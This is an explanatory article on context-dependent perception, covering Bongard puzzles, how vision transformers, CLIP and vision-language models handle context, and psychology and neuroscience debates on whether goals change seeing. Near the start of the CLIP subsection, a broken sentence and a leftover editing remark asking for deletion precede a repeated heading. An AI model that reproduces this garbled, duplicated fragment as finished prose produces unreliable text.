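# Context-Dependent Perception in Vision Models: One Image, Different Readings

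## How one image can have several correct readings

Context-dependent perception is the ability to interpret the same picture differently depending on an object's surroundings, the other pictures shown alongside, and the viewer's goal. A *reading* is what an observer takes a picture, or an object in it, to show. People change their readings many times a day, mostly without noticing. Researchers also study this ability in vision models, computer programs that take images as input, because a program can label photographs very well and still be unable to change its reading to suit the situation.

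A drawing with crossing lines makes a small, exact example. It comes from Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Bongard-LOGO*, a collection of computer-generated puzzles in the style of the Bongard problems, which the Russian computer scientist M. M. Bongard devised more than fifty years earlier. Each puzzle has two sets of six drawings, and the solver must find the rule that every drawing in one set obeys and every drawing in the other set breaks. In one puzzle the rule is "four straight lines". In another it is "six straight lines". The same drawing fits both. If a line that runs through a crossing counts as one line, the drawing has four. If a crossing cuts the lines that meet there, it has six. (A single crossing is enough to make the difference, since it turns two lines into four pieces.)

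The drawing alone doesn't settle which count is right, so the solver has to look at the other eleven drawings. Bongard's own problems contain the same conflict. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, pointed out that problem 85 works only if lines continue through a crossing, while problem 87 works only if crossings split them.

Linhares also supplied a notation for this, which Nie and colleagues adopted with one letter changed. If X is the object and P is perception, context-free perception is P(X), a function that gives each object one description. Context-dependent perception is P(X, C), where C is the context, so the same X can receive different descriptions in different contexts. For the crossing lines, P(X, C₁) is "four lines" and P(X, C₂) is "six lines", and no function of X alone can return both. Nie and colleagues' example of P(X) is the ordinary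 image classifier, which labels a photograph of a cat "cat" without using any other image.

A second example is an equilateral triangle that counts as "equilateral triangle" in one puzzle and merely as "convex" in another. This is a milder case than the crossing lines. The triangle is both equilateral and convex, so the context only determines which true description matters. The lines require a choice between readings, because one rule for counting them excludes the other.

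The notation doesn't specify where the object X ends and the context C begins, so calling a model "context-free" means little without a definition of X. If X is a cup, the table around it is part of the context. But if X is the whole photograph, the table is part of X, and a classifier that labels the cup differently on a different table is still computing P(X).

### Kinds of context and kinds of failure

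Context here means anything outside an object that affects how it should be read, and it comes in three kinds. The most familiar is the surrounding scene. A small white disc is a tablet next to a glass of water and a button on the front of a shirt. The second is a set of comparison images, as in the Bongard problems. A photograph of a dalmatian shows a dog when the other photographs are of cats, but a dalmatian when they are of other dogs. The third is the stated task. A heavy cookbook is a doorstop to someone who needs to prop a door open and a source of recipes to someone planning dinner.

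Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, distinguish visual context, such as the scene in which an object appears, from task context, where participants do different things with the same object. Comparison images don't fit neatly into either category. They are visual, but they lie outside the image being interpreted and usually come with a task, such as "find the rule".

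A viewer can make two opposite mistakes. A *missed change* is keeping a reading when the context calls for another. For example, a family that has sorted its holiday photographs by person now wants them sorted by place, but one helper still puts the beach picture in the pile for grandmother. An *unwanted change* is switching to a new reading when nothing relevant has changed, as when a friend looking at one photograph answers "four" to "How many people are in this photograph?" and "five" to "Count the people in this photograph."

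A model can avoid one of these failures and still commit the other. A model that gives every picture one fixed reading never makes an unwanted change, but it misses every change it should make. A model whose reading shifts with each word of the question may look flexible on a test that only rewards change. Identifying either failure also requires a judgement about which differences are relevant. In a Bongard problem, the rule determines this, but when someone asks a model to describe a room "as a security guard would", it is much less clear how much the description should change.

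### Perception, selection and wording

Two observers can describe the same picture differently for at least three reasons. They may have perceived different things, perceived the same things but mentioned different ones, or mentioned the same things in different words.

*Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) examines how vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, describe affordances, the uses that an object offers to a particular agent. For one photograph, a neutral request produced a "dining table" with a flat surface for meals, work or socializing. A request that assigned the role of a security professional produced the same dining table, but with the use "Barrier". Farzulla chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such changes happen.

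The model's internal features for the table may have differed between the two requests. A more modest explanation is that the features were the same and supported both uses, and the role affected only which use the model included in its answer. We can't tell from the text alone which explanation is right. Farzulla therefore calls such answers "affordance reports", to distinguish them from perception and from any test of whether the table would really stop anyone.

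Comparing answers by their wording can exaggerate how much a reading has changed. A measure that counts shared words treats "couch" and "sofa" as entirely different, even though the reading is the same. An empty answer shares no words with any other, so a careless comparison can count it as a completely different reading. Farzulla found and corrected this error in an earlier version of the same study.

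The crossing lines are a clearer example because four and six are different counts, and a solver asked for the number of lines has to give one. Even so, a correct change from four to six shows only that the observer can produce both counts. It does not show at what stage the observer separated the lines. For a model, finding that stage requires measurements inside the network, which require some knowledge of how the network is built.

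### How an image classifier works

A program receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. An image classifier uses the grid to compute a score for every label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Most of the computation happens in its *vision encoder*, the network that turns the image into *features*, which are lists of numbers used in later processing.

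Many current encoders descend from the Vision Transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), applying a type of network that had become standard for text to pieces of images. As Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder first cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 pixels on a side. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 768 numbers, which a learned calculation converts into the patch's first set of features.

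At this stage each patch's features depend on that patch only. *Attention* then mixes them. For every patch the network computes three further lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one patch's query with the keys of all the patches, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to take an average of the values. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

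where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that produces the weights. The network adds the result to the patch's features and repeats the process over many layers. Each layer runs several of these operations side by side, and each one is an *attention head*.

The model has to join up a line that crosses several patches somewhere in this process. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, found attention heads that contribute to this in a range of vision transformers, including the encoders DINOv2 and CLIP. They drew single coloured blobs, slid one patch of the outline in and out of line with its neighbours, and measured how strongly the neighbouring patches attended to it. In some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attention peaked when the outline joined up and was weaker when the patch held the same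 pixels at an angle that broke the curve. They then disabled the five heads with the strongest effect and tested a small classifier that used the features to tell whether two patches belonged to the same object. It often lost more accuracy on intact shapes than on scrambled ones.

Tartaglini and Lepori used blobs and open curves and did not test the two readings of a crossing. Still, an attention head that links patches along a smooth path would seem to favour the four-line reading, and in a plain classifier it would do so whichever puzzle the drawing came from. The classifier receives only one image, so comparison images and tasks cannot influence it. The surrounding scene can affect its features, because attention connects the patches of the cup with those of the table.

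### CLIP and the late arrival of text

CLIP, a model from 2021, made the list of labels flexible. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced it, describes a training set of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021)

 — that sentence came out garbled, so please delete this subsection's opening up to here. It restarts below.

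### CLIP and the late arrival of text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that lets users change the list of labels. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Training moves an image's features closer to those of its own text and further from those of other texts. To classify a picture, a user puts each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", and CLIP picks the label whose features are closest to the image's (*Generative Models*, 2026).

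The user can swap "cat" and "dog" for "bookshelf" and "remote control" without retraining. The image's features stay the same because the image encoder never receives the text. If those features mostly reflect the cat in the middle of the room, the model has little information for answering a question about the remote control.

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, measured how much a text description helps a vision model find a small object. They edited objects such as a fruit bowl into photographs of kitchens and other scenes. Each model then had to find another picture of the same type of scene with the same object in it. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding the object's description to CLIP's features after encoding improved its result by only 0.02%. Feeding the description into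 DINOv2 during encoding, through added attention layers, raised its accuracy to 96%. The task favors the ability the researchers built in, but the comparison shows that a model's ability to find a small object can depend on when it receives the text.

### How a vision-language model works

A VLM adds a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder computes features for the patches, and a small network called a projector converts them into *visual tokens*, which are lists of numbers of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The visual tokens and the question's tokens form a single sequence, and the language model applies attention across all of it.

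Most designs merge patches before passing them to the language model. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, which is easily large enough to contain a crossing. The model in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges four neighbouring features into one token. It also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes merging in blocks of nine.

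The order of the image and the question matters because these language models commonly use a causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later ones. If the image comes first, the visual tokens are the same whatever the question is, so any change of reading has to happen in the tokens of the question or the answer. If the question comes first, it can alter the visual tokens, as Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*.

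Comparison images also enter as visual tokens, so a VLM that accepts several images can receive all three kinds of context, unlike a plain classifier. With a causal mask, however, the eleven later drawings in a Bongard problem can't affect the tokens of the first. If the puzzle requires splitting the first drawing's lines where they cross, the model has to do this at later tokens, using features the encoder computed before the rule was available.

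Some designers have introduced the text earlier in the model. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the question to the vision encoder. Across nine benchmarks, the resulting VLMs gained 1.5 points on average at one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 1.3 points at three billion. These small average gains suggest that general-purpose features already hold what most benchmark questions need. The gains reached six points on tasks such as questions about scanned documents, perhaps because a page of print contains far more than any one question asks about. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) instead drops the separate encoder, so that patches and words pass through one network from the start.

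## What goals and tasks change in human vision

The designer of a vision-language model can decide whether a question reaches the vision encoder or only the language model behind it. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about which arrangement people have. They agree that goals and knowledge affect what people report about a picture, but disagree about whether these alter seeing itself, which would make perception *cognitively penetrable*, or only where people look beforehand and what they conclude afterwards.

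### Where people look

Nobody disputes that a question can redirect the eyes. The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus gave the classic demonstration in *Eye Movements and Vision*, which appeared in English in 1967. Yarbus recorded one person's gaze on Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor*, in which a gaunt man walks into a room where a family is sitting. The person viewed the picture seven times for three minutes each, once freely and six times with a question or instruction. When Yarbus asked for the ages of the people, the gaze went mostly from face to face. When he asked how well off the family was, it spent more time on clothes and furniture. (With one viewer, the records can't establish how much these paths vary from person to person.)

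The same thing happens outside the laboratory. *Tasks and their role in visual neuroscience* (Kay, Bonnen and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Land and Hayhoe, who tracked people's eyes while they prepared food and compared the timing of each look with their hand movements.

An eye movement changes what reaches the most sensitive part of the retina, much as cropping a photograph changes what a model receives. So Yarbus's records are compatible with every position in the dispute. Cases where the input stays the same are harder.

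### The New Look and Pylyshyn's answer

In 1947 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than rich children did. Their paper started a movement called the New Look. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn says in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* that it inspired about 300 experiments over the next decade.

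Bruner theorized that perceiving works like guessing and checking. The viewer picks up a few cues, forms a hypothesis about the object, tests it against further cues, and keeps or replaces it. Since hypotheses can come from anywhere, including memory and desire, Bruner drew no firm line between perception and thought. In one experiment, Bruner and Minturn showed people a broken "B" that could equally be read as a "13". People more often reported the kind of character they expected, whether a letter or a number.

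Many of the early results didn't last. The psychologists Firestone and Scholl recount in *Cognition does not affect perception* that other researchers could reproduce the coin effect only when people judged the coins from memory. By the 1970s the movement had lost momentum.

Pylyshyn accepted that expectations affect what people think they are looking at, and proposed that they do so at two points. Before visual processing, attention selects a location or an object. After it, memory and judgement identify what is there. The stage between, *early vision*, computes a description of the visible surfaces, including their shape in depth. In his account, beliefs and goals can't affect that computation.

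Pylyshyn calls a process penetrable only if beliefs and goals change its output in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because learning a new fact changes the answer in a way that follows from the fact. Strengthening the response to a feature doesn't qualify, because it has no such logical relation to what the person believes.

Visual illusions are good evidence for this view. Two identical grey rectangles on different backgrounds still look different after the viewer learns that they match. The backgrounds are context, and they affect what the viewer sees. Pylyshyn, and later Firestone and Scholl, accept this because visual processes can take the background into account without using the viewer's beliefs. In the notation P(X, C), their view allows C to include the surrounding scene but not the task.

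The broken "B" is a harder case for both sides. Pylyshyn can say that early vision delivered the same strokes and the same gap to everyone, and that expectation acted when people identified the character. This answer is coherent, but it would work for almost any experiment in which people name what they see. The claim about early vision is therefore much narrower than it first sounds. It leaves most readings in the sense used here, such as "a letter" or "a tablet", open to influence from goals.

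### Firestone and Scholl's pitfalls

In 2016 Firestone and Scholl argued more broadly that none of the more than 175 papers they had counted since 1995 established an effect of desires, emotions, actions or language on what we see, including our conscious experience. They traced the reported effects to six recurring mistakes in experiments.

One mistake is to look only for results that would confirm the theory. Firestone and Scholl illustrate it with El Greco, whose elongated figures some people once blamed on defective eyesight. If he had seen the world stretched, he would have seen his canvas stretched too, and the distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that thinking about unethical acts makes a room look darker. In the original experiment, people rated the room's brightness with a number. They instead had people choose a matching grey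 patch. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should have vanished. The effect remained, so it can't have come from how the room looked.

Researchers can also mistake a change in judgement for a change in perception. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. Woods and colleagues repeated the experiment with different instructions. They found the effect when they asked participants to take nonvisual factors into account and say how far away the target felt, but not when they asked how far away it looked.

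People also try to give experimenters the answers they seem to want. In a well-known study, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. Durgin and colleagues told some wearers that the backpack held monitoring equipment, and the effect disappeared. Many participants revealed in interviews afterwards that they had guessed the hypothesis, and only those participants showed the effect.

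Some experiments change the stimulus along with the mental state that supposedly affects perception. A live tarantula may frighten people more than a plush toy, but it also differs in size, colour and movement. The remaining two pitfalls involve memory, which can speed up recognition without changing appearance, and attention, which Firestone and Scholl compare to moving the eyes or switching off the lights. In their view, attention changes the input, which vision then processes in the same way as before.

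The case studies are convincing, and the backpack experiment in particular should worry anyone who tests the effect of an instruction. But for many of the 175 papers, Firestone and Scholl argue only that an innocent explanation is plausible. The El Greco test applies only to distortions that would also affect the measuring scale. If looking for cars made only cars easier to see, we couldn't detect that with a scale of grey patches.

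### Lupyan's defence of attention

In *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know*, Lupyan (2017) argues that attention should count as a way in which cognition affects perception, rather than as something to rule out. On this view, attending is a mental act that depends on goals and knowledge, and it changes what people see.

The comparison with eye movements works fairly well for attention to a place. Attending to the left helps a viewer see anything on the left, whether they were looking for a car or a pedestrian. But people can also attend to a kind of thing, such as dogs or letters, wherever it appears. Attention then helps them see that kind of thing, so the benefit depends on the content of the goal, which is close to what Pylyshyn's own definition requires.

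Lupyan also answers the objection that attention, rather than cognition, produces the effect. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had compared the case to a person who raises their heart rate by touching their toes a hundred times, which hardly makes heart rate penetrable by thought. Lupyan replies with a placebo experiment by Pollo and colleagues. People who believed they had received a painkiller felt less pain from electric shocks, and their heart rates fell. A drug that blocks opioids removed both effects, so the belief had evidently worked by releasing the body's own opioids. Nobody would cite this mechanism to deny that the belief mattered. The analogy shows that an intermediate step doesn't disqualify an effect, although Lupyan still needs the dogs to show that attention carries the right content.

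In two demonstrations, verbal hints helped more people recognize what an image showed. Without a hint, 22 of 50 people (44%) saw a sparse line drawing as an embossed letter E. When Lupyan told another 50 that it was possible to see a letter, about 92% saw the E. In the second demonstration, about 10% of viewers found the trumpet in a photograph reduced to black and white patches, compared with about 40% of those who knew to expect a musical instrument.

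Firestone and Scholl's point about pleasing the experimenter applies to the embossed E, since the hint practically gives away the answer. The trumpet is better evidence because, in a follow-up, people who saw such images as meaningful were also better at deciding whether two of them were identical. That task has a correct answer, and the improvement was accompanied by a larger early electrical response in the brain. A name may simply make two blotchy images easier to compare, but eagerness to please wouldn't explain the improvement.

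Pylyshyn's claim is consistent with these findings, because he places identification outside early vision and the viewer has to identify the trumpet. The findings are harder to reconcile with Firestone and Scholl's claim, which covers everything the viewer consciously sees, because the patches do seem to look different once the trumpet appears. Ambiguous drawings such as the Necker cube raise the same difficulty, since viewers can partly reverse them at will. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "perception" means and partly about when and where in the brain a goal takes effect, which researchers can measure.

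### The same objects under different tasks

Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, paired each of four tasks with each of eight kinds of object, including cows, trees and motorbikes. Before each picture, the viewer saw a word indicating what to judge: the colour of the object's outline, the direction of its tilt, whether it was natural or man-made, or whether it was larger or smaller than an oven. The possible answers appeared in random positions after the picture had gone, so the viewer couldn't prepare a button press. The 17 participants answered correctly on about 97% of trials.

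The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and can track changes millisecond by millisecond. They trained classifiers to identify from the recordings which object a person was viewing and which task they were doing. Information about the object peaked 104 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Information about the task began to rise only at 242 milliseconds and peaked at 638.

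The task affected the object signals late in processing. Between 542 and 833 milliseconds, the classifier distinguished the objects better when people were judging size or origin than when they were judging outline or tilt. A classifier trained on one type of task worked just as well on the other, so the task seems to have made the object signals stronger or weaker without changing their pattern.

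However, none of these tasks requires a different reading of the object. Someone judging the colour of a cow's outline still sees a cow. In this respect, the experiment is more like the equilateral triangle than the crossing lines.

MEG also combines signals from many parts of the brain, which can hide a change in one of them. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) found that patterns of response to objects differed between tasks, in prefrontal cortex and in high-level visual areas. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, so it shows where activity occurs more precisely than when. Task effects also appear in recordings from single cells. Kay and colleagues describe a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex whose order of preference among coloured shapes changed when the animal went from looking at a central dot to comparing shapes.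 A uniform increase in response can't explain this change, because it would have preserved the order.

According to Wardle and Baker, most studies of higher visual cortex have found that changing the task has only a limited effect compared with changing the object. They suggest that task effects may be strong in early visual cortex, perhaps because people attend to different places for different tasks. Hebart and colleagues, who combined MEG with fMRI, instead found that the task mattered more, relative to the object, in higher visual areas than in early ones. This is possibly because every object appeared in the centre of the screen, so people had little reason to shift their attention to other places.

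*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* describes an fMRI experiment that found a larger change. People sorted artificial stimuli that differed in both shape and motion. When they sorted by motion, stimuli that moved differently produced less similar activity in visual cortex than stimuli with different shapes. When they sorted by shape, this reversed. The task changed which stimuli produced similar activity, so this result is much closer to the crossing lines.

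Some of these differences may reflect training rather than the current goal. The same review describes people who had learned to sort pictures of morphed cars into categories. Differences between cars that mattered for the categories still produced more distinct brain activity when people were only detecting where a car was.

### Shapes near a moving boundary

Experimenters can separate a current goal from a learned habit by repeatedly changing the rule for a task. Margaret Henderson, John Serences and Nuttida Rungratsameetaweemana did this in *Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex*, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. Their participants sorted shapes into categories during fMRI under changing rules, so the same shape could be hard to categorize under one rule and easy under another. The researchers used classifiers to measure how distinct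 the brain's responses to the shapes were.

*How Thoughts Influence What the Eyes See* (Currin, 2025), an account from Columbia Engineering, reports that brain activity changed with nearly every task, even in V1 and V2, the first two areas of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The activity patterns were most distinct for shapes near the boundary between categories, which are the hardest to sort. They were also clearer when people sorted the shapes more accurately.

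This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early visual areas pass on one standard record for the rest of the brain to interpret. Rungratsameetaweemana proposes that the extra processing occurs where it helps most. The link with accuracy fits this explanation, but it is a correlation. Greater alertness at some moments could produce both clear patterns and correct answers.

This result probably does not refute Pylyshyn, who defined early vision by what it does and warned against equating it with primary visual cortex (V1). Firestone and Scholl add that visual cortex also takes part in imagery and recall, so a goal could change activity there without changing the processes that produce sight. Because fMRI is slow, it could also be hard to tell a change in V1's first response from a signal that reached V1 from elsewhere after the person had decided.

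### Putting the task into a model of vision

Kay and colleagues think neuroscientists have neglected the observer's task because they have concentrated on controlling the image. Many models of visual cortex are *stimulus-computable*, meaning they can predict the brain's response to any image. In the earlier notation, they compute P(X). Kay and colleagues want models that also include the task.

They define a task as a goal together with a strategy, meaning all the operations the observer uses to reach the goal, so two people who press the same buttons for different reasons are doing different tasks. The experimenter controls the instructions but not necessarily the task, because a participant may misunderstand the instructions or follow them in an unexpected way.

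The framework uses three levels of explanation from the vision scientist David Marr. Kay and colleagues work through an example in which an observer presses one button if a picture contains a person and another if it doesn't.

At the *computational* level, the modeller specifies the goal, including what counts as a person when the figure is barely visible. At the *algorithmic* level, the modeller specifies the operations. The observer might look for whole bodies or only for faces, and must also weigh the evidence and choose which button to press. At the *implementational* level, the modeller matches these operations to brain activity and asks what that activity would look like if the observer were doing something else.

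A viewer could find people in a photograph by looking for faces or by looking for bodies. The two strategies would give the same answer for most holiday photographs but different answers for a person seen from behind, so whether an experimenter can tell them apart depends on the test pictures.

Kay and colleagues apply the same standard to artificial networks. A network can sort images correctly, but it isn't an explanation of the task until someone has worked out which operations it uses. They mention that a network can be told what to do through an input that encodes the current task or through a numerical summary of written instructions. Written instructions can also cover tasks that the network wasn't trained on.

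The framework is a programme of research and makes few predictions of its own. Its authors acknowledge this, describing it as a compact statement of common ideas. They also note that the effects of task are limited, since high-level visual areas keep their preferences for particular categories across tasks, and faces activate face-related areas even under anaesthesia.

### How a goal could take effect

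Suppose someone is looking at a photograph of a busy street, and consider how an instruction could change the answer they give.

The instruction "Watch the left pavement" calls for *spatial attention*. The viewer selects a region, with or without moving their eyes. Neurons that respond to that region become more active, and later stages receive a stronger signal from everything in it. The increase is the same for the cyclist, the dog and the litter bin on the left.

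A viewer looking for anything red is using *feature attention*. Neurons tuned to the chosen property respond more strongly across the whole scene. The property can be as complex as a category. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment in which people kept their eyes on a central point and watched the same films while searching for either humans or vehicles. The search greatly changed which categories parts of the brain responded to, especially in high-level visual cortex and prefrontal cortex.

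*Feedback* is the obvious candidate for how both kinds of attention reach visual cortex. The first wave of activity runs from the eyes through V1 to higher areas. Areas that hold the current goal then send signals back, which alter activity in visual cortex while the picture is still in view. Li, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Feedback from human posterior parietal cortex enables visuospatial category representations*, used fMRI to estimate the influence of one area on another while people sorted stimuli by coarse or fine spatial detail. They concluded that feedback from parietal cortex carries category information as far back as V1. Kim, Aquino and colleagues, in *Task Goals Reorganize Visual Codes in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*, attribute a similar reorganization in a higher visual area to medial frontal cortex. However, feedback alone doesn't prove that a goal is involved, because, as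 Kay and colleagues point out, some of its effects occur when the picture is irrelevant to the task, or even under anaesthesia.

Finally, the visual response could stay the same while the viewer applies a different *decision rule* to it. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, measures this separately from the ability to see the difference. If H is the share of cyclists that a viewer reports and F is the share of cyclist-free pictures in which the viewer reports one anyway, sensitivity is

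d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Say a viewer has an H of 84% and an F of 16%. After a warning never to miss a cyclist, H rises to 98% and F to 50%. The answers have changed a great deal, but d′ is about 2 in both cases, so the viewer has become more willing to say "yes" and no better at telling the pictures apart. An increase in d′ would rule out a mere change of willingness. It wouldn't locate the improvement in early vision, because any step before the decision could have caused it.

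Changing the sorting rule can also move the boundary between categories. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) measured electrical activity at the scalp while people sorted pictures into animals and non-animals, or into birds and non-birds. They concluded that the representations themselves adapt to the distinction the task requires. If only the final rule changed, the signals that separate birds from other animals should have been alike under both instructions until the decision.

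### Telling the mechanisms apart

These explanations can all apply to a person at once, so an experiment has to hold some of them constant. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment that does this for spatial attention. People viewed the same faces while watching for a repeated identity, watching for a small dot on the face, or doing a task at the central point. The identity and dot tasks both drew attention to the face, but the regions of the image that face-selective areas responded to changed much more in the identity task, so spatial attention can't be the whole explanation.

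A fuller version of the shape-and-motion experiment would show the moving shapes in the centre of the screen, with the viewer's gaze fixed, and an irrelevant patch of moving dots off to one side. If switching the sorting task changes only spatial attention, responses should differ little between the two tasks, because shape and motion occupy the same place. If it changes feature attention, the response to motion should be stronger when viewers sort by motion, even for the ignored dots. If it changes only the decision rule, activity in visual cortex before the decision should be the same in both tasks, and d′ should not change.

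Showing that a change comes from feedback requires evidence about its timing and cause. Strong evidence would be a change that began well after the first visual response and disappeared when a magnetic pulse disrupted the suspected source. An earlier change wouldn't rule out feedback, because people who know the task in advance can prepare. In Hebart and colleagues' recordings, information about the task reappeared about 200 milliseconds before the picture was shown, so a goal could in principle alter even the first response.

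Measurements of the timing differ. *From Vision to Decision*, a conference abstract by Duan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), reports that the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, reduces irrelevant features at 120 to 150 milliseconds, earlier than Hebart and colleagues' 242. Both figures could be right, because Duan and colleagues describe the loss of particular features, while Hebart and colleagues measured when the task became detectable in the recordings.

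### What a model would have to do

A model that answered Hebart and colleagues' four questions correctly would match their participants' behaviour, but very little else. It might compute the same features for every question and use them to select different answers. That would still resemble the early part of the human response, in which information about the object peaks long before the task has a measurable effect. In this respect, a vision encoder that never receives the question is similar to human vision in the first tenth of a second after an image appears.

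To match the later findings, the task would have to change how the model represents the picture. Researchers could use Hebart and colleagues' method by training a small classifier to identify objects from the model's features under one task, then testing it under another. If the classifier still identified the objects, that would suggest the tasks share a pattern. To match the shape-and-motion result, the model would also have to change which pictures it represents as similar. In a VLM with a causal mask that receives the image first, this change would have to occur in the tokens after the image. Whether that counts as a match depends on whether researchers are comparing function or location, and no transformer layer corresponds exactly to V1.

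A prompt can also reveal the expected answer, as the unexplained backpack did, so a fair test would include prompts that are equally suggestive but irrelevant to the task.

The 2025 experiment provides the most specific result to look for in a model. When a model sorts the same shapes under changing rules, its features should separate most clearly for shapes near the current boundary, and more clearly when it sorts them correctly. Researchers could then remove this extra separation from the features, leave everything else in place, and see whether the model starts to sort the difficult shapes wrongly, which isn't practical to test in human volunteers.

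## The argument that no single description of an image fits every purpose

A vision encoder that never receives the question produces the same features for an image whatever the question is. In the 1990s, researchers who built programs to find analogies argued about whether one description could serve every purpose. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) claimed in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* that no single description could. They were criticizing programs that worked from hand-written descriptions, but their argument applies to any system that describes a situation first and uses the description afterwards.

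### From flexible perception to inseparable perception

Chalmers and colleagues use the term *high-level perception* for using concepts to make sense of information. They observe that people can take the same information in different ways, depending on the context and on their own state. Their examples come from thought as well as sight. A player sees a threat on a chessboard, and a newspaper reader understands the Iran-Contra affair, the secret American arms sales of the 1980s, in terms of Watergate.

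Chalmers and colleagues also discuss DNA. To compare it to a zipper, people need a description that includes the two strands and how they separate, but to compare it to a computer program, they need the information it carries and can mostly ignore the strands. So what belongs in a useful description depends on the comparison. A separate "representation module" would have to finish describing DNA before the comparison began, with no information about whether the strands mattered. Chalmers and colleagues conclude that perception can't be separated from the rest of cognition, even in principle.

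Chalmers and colleagues thought existing programs had hidden this problem because people wrote the descriptions. BACON, a model of scientific discovery, could find one of Kepler's laws in a table of numbers. But Kepler had many more kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, so whoever chose the table's columns had already done much of the work of discovery. They also criticized the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies such as the one between an atom and the solar system, because its results depended heavily on how its users wrote the two descriptions. The published descriptions suited their analogies very well.

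The complaint is fair, but it shows only that someone or something has to describe the image. The claim that a separate module could never do this depends on the point about timing and on the assumption that the module must deliver a short description with everything irrelevant already removed.

### How Copycat reads a string of letters

Chalmers and colleagues presented Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, as a model that describes and compares at the same time. It solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as what aabbcc should change to if abc changes to abd.

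A solver who reads aabbcc as six letters will change the last letter and answer aabbcd, while one who reads it as three pairs will change the last pair and answer aabbdd. The comparison with abc favours the pairs, because abc has three parts in alphabetical order and aabbcc has three such parts only if the solver groups its letters.

Copycat starts with little more than the letters and their positions. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), replying to Chalmers and colleagues in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, describe how small rules called *codelets* then run in a partly random order. Some codelets detect groups and sequences, some propose correspondences between parts of the strings, and some propose a rule for the change.

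On this puzzle, one codelet might link a, b and c as successive letters. In aabbcc, another might link the two a's because they are the same, while a third proposes linking the second a to the first b because they are successive. If Copycat groups the letters into pairs, aa, bb and cc form a sequence that lines up with a, b and c. The c in abc then corresponds to cc, and this correspondence makes Copycat more likely to keep the pairs. The rule "replace the last letter with its successor" must then become "replace the last group with its successor". Copycat can make this change because its designers gave it a list of concepts that may *slip* into one another.

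A number called the temperature controls how readily such slips occur. It starts high and falls as the description settles. It can rise again at a dead end, and codelets then remove parts of the old description so that a new one can form.

Copycat sometimes describes the ttt in rssttt as a group of t's and sometimes as a group of three. If abc changes to abd, the first description leads to rssuuu and the second to rsstttt. In mrrttt, only the group lengths run in order (one, two, three), so mrrtttt is the more natural answer. The better description of ttt therefore depends on the letters before it.

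Copycat shows that describing and comparing can happen together, but not that they must. Forbus and colleagues point out that Mitchell's own analysis of the program separates the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them. Copycat's perception is also very limited because it receives letters as symbols, so it cannot detect that a b looks like a flipped p. Its designers decided by hand which concepts could slip and how easily. Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's book about this research, *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, noted the related weakness that the designers also write the codelets in advance.

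### Linhares and the triangle

Linhares applied the argument to pictures. A triangle in Bongard problem 6 is one object, but in problems 85 and 91 the same arrangement must be treated as three line segments that happen to meet. A perception module that processes one drawing at a time must give the triangle the same description in every problem, so the description will be wrong in some of them. If the module uses the other drawings first, it is already comparing them to find the rule, so it is no longer separate from that search.

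As with the crossing lines, the descriptions "one triangle" and "three segments" differ in where the objects begin and end, not only in emphasis. Linhares argues that nothing in the drawing fixes those boundaries before someone interprets it.

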